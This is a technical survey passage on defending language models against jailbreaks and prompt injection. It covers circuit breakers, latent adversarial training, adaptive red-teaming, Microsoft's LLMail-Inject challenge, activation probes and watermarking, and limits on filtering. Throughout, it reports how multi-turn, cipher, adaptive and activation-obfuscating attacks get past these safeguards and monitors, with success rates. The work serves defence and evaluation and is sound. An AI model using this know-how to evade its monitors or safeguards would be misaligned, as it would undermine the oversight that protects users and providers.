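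Ordinary traffic changes as a service gains users, languages and features, so a baseline goes out of date. In the two-number example, a threshold of 3.03 flags 1% of ordinary prompts. If the average prompt then moves from (0, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), only half a standard deviation in each number, the same threshold flags about 27%. Min and colleagues found that a baseline built from general instructions did not work for emails or questions about code. Text classifiers have this problem too. Liu found that one classifier flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 30% of harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 67% in another.

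A sudden rise in alarms from one language or application, with no rise in confirmed attacks, is a sign that the baseline is out of date. Updating it can take little data. When Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the baseline, false alarms on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%. Someone has to check new examples before adding them, because any attacks among them would become part of what the detector treats as normal.

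## Circuit breakers: training the model to break off harmful answers

Circuit breakers change the model, whereas a probe or outlier score only monitors it. The model's owner trains it so that activations that would lead to harmful content become useless to the later layers, and the answer breaks off, often in gibberish. The trained model doesn't compute a score or flag attacks, so the defence adds no computation when the model runs, but the defender has no threshold to adjust and no record of attempted attacks. Someone who downloads the weights can't simply leave the defence out, as they could a separate detector.

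### Representation rerouting

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard method, representation rerouting. It uses a frozen copy of the original model, a second copy to train, and two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a model without refusal training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless prompts that sound harmful.

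Let $h(x)$ be the frozen model's activation on text $x$, and $h'(x)$ the trained model's activation at the same token and layer. On harmful text, training lowers the rerouting loss

$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h\cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the original activation is (3, 4) and the trained model currently produces (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the loss is

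$$\frac{3\times 4+4\times 3}{5\times 5}=0.96.$$

The activation has hardly turned, so training keeps turning it. At (4, −3), the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, and training stops turning the activation. Turning it all the way to (−3, −4) would give a cosine of −1, but the loss uses the maximum of the cosine and 0, so it would not fall any further.

On harmless text, training lowers the retain loss, which is the distance between the two activations:

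$$L_{\text{retain}} = \|h-h'\|.$$

A harmless activation that drifts from (3, 4) to (4, 3) costs $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and only an unchanged one costs nothing. The total loss at step $t$ of $T$ is

$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{reroute}}+\alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. Rerouting has all the weight at the start, and by the end the two terms count equally.

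Zou and colleagues applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and trained small add-on matrices in layers 0 to 20. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so the layers after 20 are unchanged and receive vectors unlike any they were trained to process. This is probably why the output becomes incoherent.

The training data must be chosen more carefully when a model already refuses well. For Llama-3, Zou and colleagues added refusals to the retain set so that training would not damage the model's ability to refuse. In some circuit-breaker examples, they also removed the harmful request and kept only the answer, because a visible request tends to trigger a refusal, and the circuit breaker has to work after refusal has failed.

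A later variant, in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), uses distance for harmful text too. In the example, the rerouting loss has already reached its minimum at (4, −3), but a distance-based loss would be lower at (8, −6), which is further from (3, 4).

### The case for the method and the first results

Zou and colleagues argue that refusal training leaves the model able to produce harmful content, so an attacker who gets past the refusal can still obtain it. Adversarial training, which trains a model to withstand particular attacks, often fails against new ones. An attacker can ask for something harmful in endless ways, but there are far fewer kinds of harmful answer, and a defender can collect examples of those. They describe the internal representation behind a harmful output as "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". If they are right, a circuit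 breaker trained without any attacks should work against all of them.

The team tested two open models on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with ten conditions ranging from a plain request to direct manipulation of the activations. A selection of the attack success rates:

| Attack | Mistral-7B, before | Mistral-7B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
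| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG suffixes | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Attacker sets the input vectors directly | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| **Average of all ten** | **76.7%** | **9.8%** | **38.1%** | **3.8%** |

Attacks on an adversarially trained Mistral succeeded 31.7% of the time on average, and that model was a noticeably worse assistant. Circuit breakers barely affected general ability. On MT-Bench, which grades conversation out of 10, Mistral's score went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama's from 8.05 to 8.00. In a model that also reads images, circuit breakers cut the success rate of attacks using computed images from 91.0% to 14.3%.

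The training affected harmless users more than those scores suggest. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama. Zou and colleagues point out that Claude 3 Opus refused 20.6%. Still, an increase of four percentage points, like Llama's, would mean 400,000 more refusals a day in a service that handles 10 million harmless requests daily.

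They also trained probes on the same data and set them to refuse about as much of WildChat as the circuit-breaker models did. This comparison is fairer than most because the methods share training data and have similar false-alarm rates. Across five of the conditions, attacks on Llama succeeded 9.0% of the time against a linear probe, 6.8% against a probe with a small neural network and 3.1% against rerouting. On Mistral the figures were 19.0%, 14.3% and 11.2%, and the neural-network probe did better than rerouting in two of the five conditions. The attacks did not target the probes, so the comparison may overstate how well the probes work.

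One of the paper's own experiments limits its claim of generality. When the team trained circuit breakers on one category of harm and tested them on others, the protection depended largely on how similar the categories were. Defenders therefore still have to anticipate which kinds of harm attackers might seek, even if they don't need to know what form the attack will take.

### Latent adversarial training

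Latent adversarial training also works on activations, but it trains the model to behave well in spite of a disturbance. ("Latent" refers to the model's internal activations.) Ordinary adversarial training searches for prompts that break the model and trains it to refuse them, and the search takes a lot of computation. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, skip the prompts and disturb the activations directly. If $f_\theta$ stands for the layers before the disturbance and $g_\theta$ for those after it, training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

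$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\; y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful request, $y_i$ is a refusal and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model is from producing it. The disturbance $\delta_i$ has a limited size, and the training program picks it to make the harmful answer more likely. Rerouting specifies what should happen to the activations and lets the output collapse. Latent adversarial training specifies the output, a normal refusal, and leaves the activations free.

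On Llama-3-8B, a version of the method that also disturbed the input vectors cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 19.7% to 0.9% and of PAIR from 8.9% to 3.3%. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones, but its score on MMLU, a broad academic test, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. Plain refusal training on the same data raised PAIR's success rate to 14.3%. The method took nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while adversarial training with GCG suffixes, run on Llama-2, took more than 6,500 times as much.

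### The later record

The first setback came within about a month, when Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the test in which the attacker sets the input vectors directly. Their attack succeeded on every request against both released models, compared with 15.7% and 9.6% in the original paper. It also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, and Schwinn and Geisler call this attacker unrealistically strong for a closed model. The attacker is realistic for an open-weight model, though, and there it matters much less that the defence can't be left out.

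An attack through an ordinary chat window was more damaging. For Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, experienced testers worked on 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three people tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each, and they could hold a conversation with the model:

| Defence (all on Llama-3-8B) | Any of six automated attacks succeeded | Human testers succeeded |
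|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| Cygnet | 0% (from Zou and colleagues) | 70.4% |

Cygnet, a model from the security firm Gray Swan, combines circuit breakers with other controls on activations. It did best in the automated tests but worse than plain rerouting against human testers. Successful jailbreaks of the rerouted model took 13.9 minutes on average. The testers did not attack an undefended Llama, so we can't tell from the study how much the defences slowed them down.

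Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested an automated multi-turn attack called Crescendo on both the original Llama-3-8B and a version with circuit breakers. It succeeded 64.2% of the time against the original and 54.2% against the version with circuit breakers. To find out why, they examined five conversations that had got past the breaker. They trained small classifiers on activations from single-turn examples, and these separated harmful from harmless examples with more than 99% accuracy. When the model processed its final, harmful answer after the whole conversation, the classifiers labelled most of the answer's tokens harmless. They rated the same answer much more harmful when only the plain harmful request came before it.

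The sample is only five conversations, all of them successful attacks, but it contradicts the premise that a harmful answer has the same internal representation however the attacker obtained it. The circuit breaker had learned to act on one region of activations, and in these conversations the model gave harmful answers while its activations stayed outside that region.

More recent results are more favorable to circuit breakers. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran five multi-turn attacks on the same base model, and circuit breakers cut their average success from 45.6% to 17.0%. For Crescendo alone, success fell from 61.0% to 18.9%, a much larger drop than Bullwinkel and colleagues found. The two teams used different requests, which may matter a lot. In the earlier study, circuit breakers cut success from 55.6% to 7.1% on one of ten requests, but success rose from 52.9% to 62.5%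 on another. Each request had at most 20 attempts, so some of that spread is chance.

Gong and colleagues' own defence rewords each answer so that an attacker's automated judge misjudges the attack's progress. Combined with circuit breakers, it reduced the average attack success rate to 3.0%, slightly below the 4.0% expected if the two worked independently. Human attackers who read the answers themselves don't rely on such a judge, so the combination would probably be less effective against testers like Li and colleagues'.

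Could a defender simply add multi-turn conversations to the training data? Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, tried this on Llama-3-8B and measured how often the model then refused harmless prompts that sound harmful, using OR-Bench and a similar set called PHTest:

| Version | ActorAttack succeeds | Crescendo succeeds | OR-Bench prompts refused | PHTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
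| Original | 58.5% | 34% | 8% | 13.7% |
| Circuit breakers with multi-turn data | 16.5% | 10% | 36% | 52% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 10% | 8% | 28.7% |

The retrained breaker stopped most attempts with both multi-turn attacks but refused half of the prompts in PHTest. According to Lu and colleagues, the activations for harmless questions on sensitive subjects, such as what methamphetamine does to the body, lie so close to those for harmful questions that rerouting disrupts both. X-Boundary adds these harmless questions to the retain set and uses a third loss to push their activations at right angles to the activations for refusals. Most harmful activations end up among the refusal activations after training. X-Boundary removed most of the extra refusals while barely reducing robustness, though the test did not include attacks adapted to it.

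Circuit breakers protect against single-turn attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence, as originally claimed. Li and colleagues confirmed this with six attacks of their own choosing, and *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) also describes circuit breaking as effective against a wide range of prompt-based attacks. The original claim that the method works against any attack has not held up. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues reported 100% attack success against circuit breakers on HarmBench. The method makes jailbreaks harder to find, which is worth 20 minutes of training, but a defender shouldn't rely on it to stop a persistent attacker.

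### What a defender needs, and how failure shows

Circuit breakers require access to the model's weights and a training run. For the original models, the run took only 150 steps and 20 minutes on a single data-centre chip. Collecting good examples of the harms to block, and of the harmless questions that most resemble them, is likely to take much longer. If the model refuses too much, the defender has to change the data or the loss weights and train again. Each new model also needs its own training run and tests.

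A model can fail on harmless prompts by giving garbled answers. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help", the usual way to count refusals, misses these answers, so Zou and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the answers. A garbled answer is worse for the user than a refusal because it gives no reason. Li and colleagues' testers reported that one garbled reply spoiled the rest of the conversation and forced them to start again. With latent adversarial training, the testers instead saw cut-off answers, and refusals of harmless questions once the model had refused something.

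A tripped breaker is easy to detect. Zou and colleagues found that the activation vectors often grow much longer when it trips, and they suggest using a probe to detect this, so that the system can stop the answer and show the user a proper message. If the breaker fails to trip on a harmful request, the model gives a fluent answer that looks like any other helpful reply, and the activations don't show this change. Only a separate monitor, such as an exchange classifier, could catch that answer.

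## Testing against attackers who know the defence

Most of the detection rates in earlier sections come from attacks that existed before the defence did. These tests are quick and easy to repeat, but they don't include adaptive attackers, who know how the defence works and change their attacks to defeat it. Most defences do much worse against them.

### Why old attacks overstate protection

Suppose 100 styles of attack work on an undefended model and a new detector recognises 99 of them. If a test uses each style once, attacks succeed 1% of the time. But an attacker who discovers which style the detector misses can use only that one and succeed nearly every time. The 1% is an average over styles the tester chose, so it understates how often such an attacker would succeed.

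*BASIS* (2026) describes a defence for the open model Qwen3-8B that uses one probe to detect prompt injections and another to predict whether they will succeed. With the defence on, ordinary attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time. The researchers then tested two automated attack methods with white-box access against each probe. Three of the four combinations never succeeded, and the other succeeded 24% of the time. The average success rate was 6%, but an attacker would use the combination that works.

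*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar gap on a smaller open model. Several defences, including the text classifier PIGuard, did well against the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, but black-box attackers who could watch the results and revise their injections succeeded up to 50% of the time. According to *AutoPI* (2026), most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated in October 2025 had attack success rates above 90% once the attackers adapted, although the rates originally published for the majority were near zero.

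### How to run a better test

Testers should know the defence they are testing. Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography from 1883, holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a secret key. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (Aremu, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to monitors for language models, and points out that anyone can download the most popular guard models and practise against a copy without the provider noticing. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) asks developers to make a "best-effort attempt" to adapt existing attacks to their own defence, and names several who had not. Developers may be tempted to avoid finding flaws in their own work, so it helps to pay outsiders for each successful attack.

 

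Testers also need many tries, with feedback after each, because a model that resists nearly every attempt can still fail on many tasks. In an OpenAI test described in *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid workers kept refining their attacks on GPT-5-Mini. They succeeded on only 1.5% of attempts but on 36.2% of tasks, because they made about 33 attempts per task. Against a version trained to give priority to trusted instructions, they succeeded on 0.4% of attempts and 11.7% of tasks, even though they made about 52 attempts per task. A monitor on the model's output lowered the success rate per task to 7.1%.

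*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants broke every model, even though the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from just 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers who try repeatedly can still get past safeguards. VentureBeat reports that in tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the chance of a breach within 200 tries was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

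A good test uses both people and automated search. In 2024, human testers did far better against circuit breakers than six automated attacks, but automated attackers have improved since. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models. Its attacks succeeded substantially more often than human-written ones on the same set of prompt-injection scenarios. According to the paper, this doesn't mean the model is better than people in general. An automated attacker can also repeat the whole test after every update to the defence, which would be expensive with hired testers.

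The testers then have to confirm that the forbidden behaviour occurred. With an agent this is often easy, because software can check whether it sent the email or deleted the file. With harmful answers, something has to judge the text, and automated judges disagree widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares them with human labels on 596 answers. A classifier trained for the job caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. If 50 of 100 attacks had succeeded and these rates held, the classifier would count about 58 successes, and the weakest chat model would count three or four.

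Repeated tries make a judge's false positives more serious, because every harmless answer is another chance for the judge to wrongly report a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a comparison in which an attack that relies on many samples appeared strongest but was the weakest after a correction for the judge's false positives.

An adaptive test needs harmless cases too. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) tested a probe that scores the beginning of the model's answer. On a Llama model, the probe stopped every attack of one kind, but it also stopped every harmless comparison case, so it was not distinguishing the attacks from harmless cases. When the attackers selected prompts for their low probe scores, the probe caught 65% of them and 30% succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol that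 also measures how much less useful a defended agent is than an undefended one, and how much computation the monitor adds.

### Microsoft's email challenge

Few published tests come as close to this design as a public challenge run by Microsoft, which also tested text and activation detectors against the same attackers. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant between December 2024 and April 2025, making 461,640 submissions with 208,095 distinct prompts.

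Each submission was an email to the assistant's user. It succeeded if the assistant retrieved it, no detector flagged it, and the assistant then sent a particular message that the user had not asked for. Software checked the message, so the organisers needed no judge. In level 4, the message also had to include a figure from another email. Participants knew how each defence worked, learned after every submission which steps had succeeded, and faced no penalty for failure. The organisers kept a few details secret, including the system prompt, and participants could not see the assistant's answers.

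The text classifier was Microsoft's Prompt Shield. TaskTracker compared a model's activations before and after it read the emails. The judge was a language model with instructions that explained the assistant's job and asked it to flag injections. A further defence, spotlighting, marks outside text so that the assistant can tell it from the user's request, and flags nothing. The share of teams that eventually succeeded comes from level 4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, and the average number of tries from all levels of the first phase:

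| Defence | Inspects | Teams that succeeded | Average tries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Text | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | Nothing | 52.9% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | Activations | 44% | 159 |
| Prompted judge | Text | 31.8% | 506 |
| All four combined | Both | 16.6% | not reported |

The best and worst single detectors both inspected text, so the choice between text and activations mattered less here than what the detector could do with its input. Ordinary work emails are full of instructions to the recipient. A classifier that has learned what injections look like has trouble telling these instructions from injections, but the judge could consider whom an instruction was meant for.

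TaskTracker's middle ranking is limited evidence about how well inspecting activations works. TaskTracker used Microsoft's Phi models, so when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant, the activations came from a different model than the one under attack. The result doesn't show how well a detector would do with GPT-4o-mini's own activations.

The figures are also less precise than they look. The averages count only teams that succeeded, and the number of tries varied widely among those teams, with a standard deviation of 948 for the judge and 426 for the classifier. A few persistent teams probably account for much of each average. The smallest groups that fit the published success rates are 25 teams for TaskTracker and 22 for the judge. If the groups were about that size, the difference between 44% and 31.8% could easily be chance. The same ranking did appear across the other GPT-4o-mini levels, which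 makes it more believable.

In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded completely. The assistant called its email tool for about 19% of the submissions that a detector flagged, but for 4% of those it didn't flag. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between evading the detector and controlling the assistant. The trade-off is probably real, but these rates exaggerate it because participants also sent harmless emails to find out what the detectors would flag.

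### Replaying the attacks

After the challenge, the organisers ran every detector on all the submissions that had triggered the email tool, whichever defence they had originally faced. There were 25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second:

| Detector | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, original version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, updated version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
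| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Prompted judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The judge led on the first set, but the Phi-4 version of TaskTracker led on the second, where it missed about seven attacks and the judge missed about 129. Replaying these attacks is not another adaptive test, because most of those in each set had been aimed at a defence other than the detector being scored. A detector with high recall here may therefore catch a smaller share of attacks aimed directly at it.

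The false positive rates differed too. The organisers chose thresholds that flagged none of their synthetic harmless emails. They also ran the detectors on 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron, using the settings from the live challenge. The text classifier flagged none of these, two versions of TaskTracker flagged 4.0% and 5.7%, and the judge flagged 5.0%. A looser threshold would have let the classifier catch more attacks, perhaps many more.

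Combining the detectors so that any one of them could flag an email raised recall on the first-phase attacks to 99.8%, but this combination also flagged 10% of the Enron emails. No second-phase submission got past all the defences combined when GPT-4o-mini was the assistant, though at least three teams got past them when the assistant was the weaker Phi-3.

Between phases, the organisers had updated the classifier, TaskTracker and the judge's instructions, added defensive instructions for the assistant, and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks, so nobody can tell which change helped most.

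The challenge covered a single task, and its only text classifier was a proprietary product that other researchers can't rerun, although the organisers published its verdicts. The classifier was not among the strongest defences, so its results are a poor guide to text classifiers in general. The judge also used much more computation than the classifier, which may explain some of its lead.

The attacks collected in the challenge have since been useful for testing OpenAI's GPT-5. Without any adaptation, 22.8% of them worked, compared with at most 0.2% of the attacks in each of several older agent benchmarks. Those benchmarks, built from a few templates, had evidently become too easy.

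### Known and rewritten attacks on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared their probes with prompted Gemini models on two sets of attacks about computer security. For one set, they applied published jailbreak techniques to harmful requests. For the other, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request once, and an automated check confirmed that the answers were still harmful. They call the rewritten set "adaptive red teaming", but nobody tuned the rewrites against any of the detectors.

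| Detector | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 2.41% | 42.46% | 0.7% | 6.71% |
| Same probe design, scores combined differently | 3.58% | 22.97% | 0.5% | 12.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.74% | 20.65% | 0.3% | 14.09% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 10.64% | 33.87% | 0.2% | 6.71% |

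A defender who tested only known jailbreaks would choose the selected probe over Flash. But after a language model rewrote the attacks once, Flash missed half as many as the probe, so testing on the rewritten attacks would favour Flash.

Part of Flash's advantage may come from flagging prompts in this domain more readily. It flagged twice as many harmless look-alikes as the selected probe did, though fewer ordinary prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged the same number of look-alikes as the probe, and its lead on rewritten attacks was much smaller than Flash's.

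Combining the token scores differently cut the probe's misses on rewritten attacks almost to Flash's level, so its weakness doesn't seem to lie in the activations themselves. The percentages fit a test set of 431 attacks, which would mean 99 misses for the probe and 89 for Flash, a gap small enough to be chance. This version of the probe also flagged nearly as many look-alikes as Flash. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

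### Newer comparisons of text and activations

Aremu and colleagues tested two text guards, a probe and a monitor of their own on the open model Qwen2.5-7B, with thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate. The attack was AutoDAN, which searches for fluent jailbreaks. In the adapted version, the attacker practised against a stand-in for the real detector:

| Monitor | Inspects | Harmful answers missed, attack not adapted | Harmful answers missed, attack adapted |
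|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | Text | 88% | 79% |
| Probe | Activations | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermarking | Activations | 68% | 37% |

The probe went from better than both text guards to worse than both. An attacker who trains a new probe on the same model finds nearly the same direction in the activations, so prompts that evade the new probe tend to evade the original.

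Activation watermarking, the team's own method, is meant to prevent this. The provider picks a secret random direction and fine-tunes the model so that its activations point that way when it writes something harmful. The detector measures the cosine between the activations and that direction. An attacker can only practise with another random direction, which will be almost at right angles to the real one. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016.

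The idea is promising, but the 37% miss rate overstates its success. An attacker who knows about the watermark can still send the unadapted prompts, which evaded it 68% of the time. Taking the more successful attack in each row gives miss rates of 90%, 88%, 93% and 68%. The watermark still has the lowest miss rate, but by 20 percentage points rather than 42.

The same reasoning shows that the attack on the text guards was weak, since adapting it made it less successful. The attacker practised on a smaller version of Qwen3Guard, although exact copies of both guards are public. Attackers also couldn't query the deployed detector, so the experiment doesn't show how well the watermark would work against someone who learns which prompts raise an alarm.

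Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, compared a probe on the small model Qwen3-4B with a public text classifier for prompt injections. At a 5% false positive rate, the probe caught every plain injection and the classifier caught 62.5%. A white-box attack on the probe cut its recall to 47.5%, while the classifier's recall fell only to 60%. They did not attack the classifier, so this result shows only that an attack designed for one detector may not work on another.

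Such comparisons also depend on how the judge is prompted. *When Benchmarks Lie* reports that a judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect prompt injections across four versions of its instructions, with false positive rates from 1.4% to 18.9%. At a 3.5% false positive rate, a probe caught 68.2% and the best usable version of the judge caught 46.0%. In the email challenge, the judge did better than the activation detector, but the attacks in *When Benchmarks Lie* were not adaptive. A defender choosing between a judge and a probe for a particular service should try several sets of instructions for the judge, match the false positive rates on the service's own traffic, and have testers attack each detector directly.

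## Are activations harder to disguise than text?

Anthropic's reason for using probes is that an attacker can trick a model's final output, but manipulating its internal representations is much harder. This is largely true of attacks that only hide a request's meaning from someone reading the text, but not when the attacker can study the activations. The people who can do that are mainly those who have the model's weights.

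### To comply, the model has to understand

A disguised request is useful to an attacker only if the model can work out what is being requested. The model does this in its activations, so a probe may be able to detect the request there even when it is disguised in the text.

Ciphers are a good test of this argument because researchers can compare a model that can't read a cipher with one that can. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on harmful requests in five ciphers. The model couldn't read the ciphers, and the probe's AUROC was about 0.60, not far above guessing. After the team fine-tuned the model to read them, the same probe reached 0.9885 without retraining, close to its 0.999 on plain text. *Trojan-Speak* (2026) describes the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99 once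 the model could read the cipher, and reports that training the model to evade the probe made no meaningful difference. The probe's failure on text the model can't read does little harm, since the model can't fulfil those requests either.

A probe can catch far more attacks than a weak text filter. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) studies attackers who can fine-tune a model through its provider's API. On seven ciphers, a probe caught between 96.8% and 100% of harmful requests, while OpenAI's moderation filter caught at most 0.2%. However, a probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new ciphers, and adding one family of ciphers to its training data helped a lot. This seems to contradict the other two studies, where training on plain text was enough. The difference may be partly because those studies report AUROC, which doesn't depend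 on a threshold. If a cipher lowers all the scores by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but a probe with a fixed threshold misses more attacks.

Signs of harm may also survive in the activations when a jailbreak stops the model from refusing. *HARC* (2026) reports that the activation directions representing harmfulness and refusal diverge in some layers. A jailbreak could therefore suppress refusal but leave a harm signal that a probe can detect. This fits the finding by Liang and colleagues that jailbreaks weakened the signal without removing it.

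A text detector can reject a message without decoding it, though. Youstra and colleagues also told a Claude model to look out for ciphers and gave it examples. The model caught every harmful request in five of the seven ciphers, but only 46% and 81% in the two that produce innocent-looking text.

A text classifier can also be as capable as the model it guards. He et al. fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B as a text classifier and compared it with their probe on the original, using a version of AUROC that gives extra weight to low false positive rates. The two scored about the same on biology (82.2% for the probe and 82.4% for the classifier). The probe scored higher on chemistry (76.3% to 66.4%), and the classifier scored higher on a broader set of risky conversations (74.0% to 66.5%). The argument that a probe benefits from the model's own understanding is therefore strongest when the text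 classifier is much weaker than the model. In practice it usually is, because a classifier as large as the model costs too much to run on all traffic.

### The limits of a weaker filter

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that this gap in computing power can make an attack undetectable. They make three assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model, and its developers could query the model but not look inside it.
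- Time-lock puzzles exist. These lock up a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation, which running many processors at once can't shorten. This is a standard assumption in cryptography.
- Harmless prompts are varied enough for a locked message to be hidden among them.

Under these assumptions, there is a model, and a way of writing crafted prompts for it, such that every fast filter $F$ satisfies

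$$\Pr[F \text{ flags a crafted prompt}] - \Pr[F \text{ flags a harmless prompt}] \le \varepsilon$$

for a tiny $\varepsilon$. In other words, recall is practically no higher than the false positive rate. A filter that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts catches about 0.1% of these attacks, which is no better than flagging prompts at random. The model has time to open the message and obey it, but the filter doesn't have time to find out that there is a message. Unlike ordinary ciphertext, these prompts also look harmless, so the filter can't reject them for being unreadable.

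The theorem shows only that some models can't be protected by filters, although Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents it as covering any system based on them. The model in the proof has a special mode for opening the puzzle and obeying the message, and Ball and colleagues conceded in 2025 that this may be contrived. They also note that security flaws that first looked artificial have later led to real thefts.

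*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the work, adds a test of two small guard models on 1,097 jailbreaks. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain text and 66% to 88% in simple ciphers. ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% in ciphers. The test shows that small guard models are easy to evade, but it doesn't show that the theorem's limit applies to them, because a better classifier could read these ciphers.

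A filter that also reads the answer avoids much of the problem. If the model replies in plain text, the filter can recognise a dangerous answer even if it couldn't understand the prompt. Ball and colleagues prove a limit for such filters too, even when they have more computing power than the model. But the limit applies only if judging the harm takes more computation than the filter has, which might be true of a business plan whose damage appears years later but probably isn't true of instructions for making a known nerve agent.

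Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't guarantee safety. This supports inspecting activations but doesn't prove that probes work. A model that obeys a hidden message has to process it, so its activations should contain some trace of the message. But a probe does far less computation than a text classifier and may not detect that trace. A proof from NIST shows that no fixed set of guardrails is robust against every adaptive prompt, which gives defenders a reason to keep updating both probes and text classifiers.

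### Present in the activations, but missed by the probe

A probe reads only the part of the activations it has learned to use. Most probes use the vector at the end of each layer, but He and colleagues also tried the outputs of the components inside the layers. Using the output of one of these components raised their score on chemistry by 7 to 12 percentage points over the usual vector, depending on the model. The usual kind of probe had therefore missed some of the information inside the model.

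Probes may also learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. This likely explains why, in *False Sense of Security* (2025), probes that were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data lost between 15 and 99 percentage points of accuracy on unfamiliar data.

Even a probe that has learned about harm may cover only some of the ways a model represents it. Youstra and colleagues trained a probe, removed the direction it used from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this 500 times. The first 100 or so directions all separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, and the signal lasted until about the 300th. An attacker may therefore be able to evade one probe without removing most of the signs of harm. A defender could also use this redundancy by training a second probe on a different direction, but that would help only if the attack hadn't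 suppressed that direction too.

The main objection to relying on activations is that a model may reach the same behaviour through many internal states. In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) had strong access to the model and could often reduce a probe's recall from 100% to 0% while the model still complied. Attackers can sometimes disguise activations by accident and with much less access. In the five multi-turn conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, attackers who could only send messages got harmful answers whose activations looked mostly harmless.

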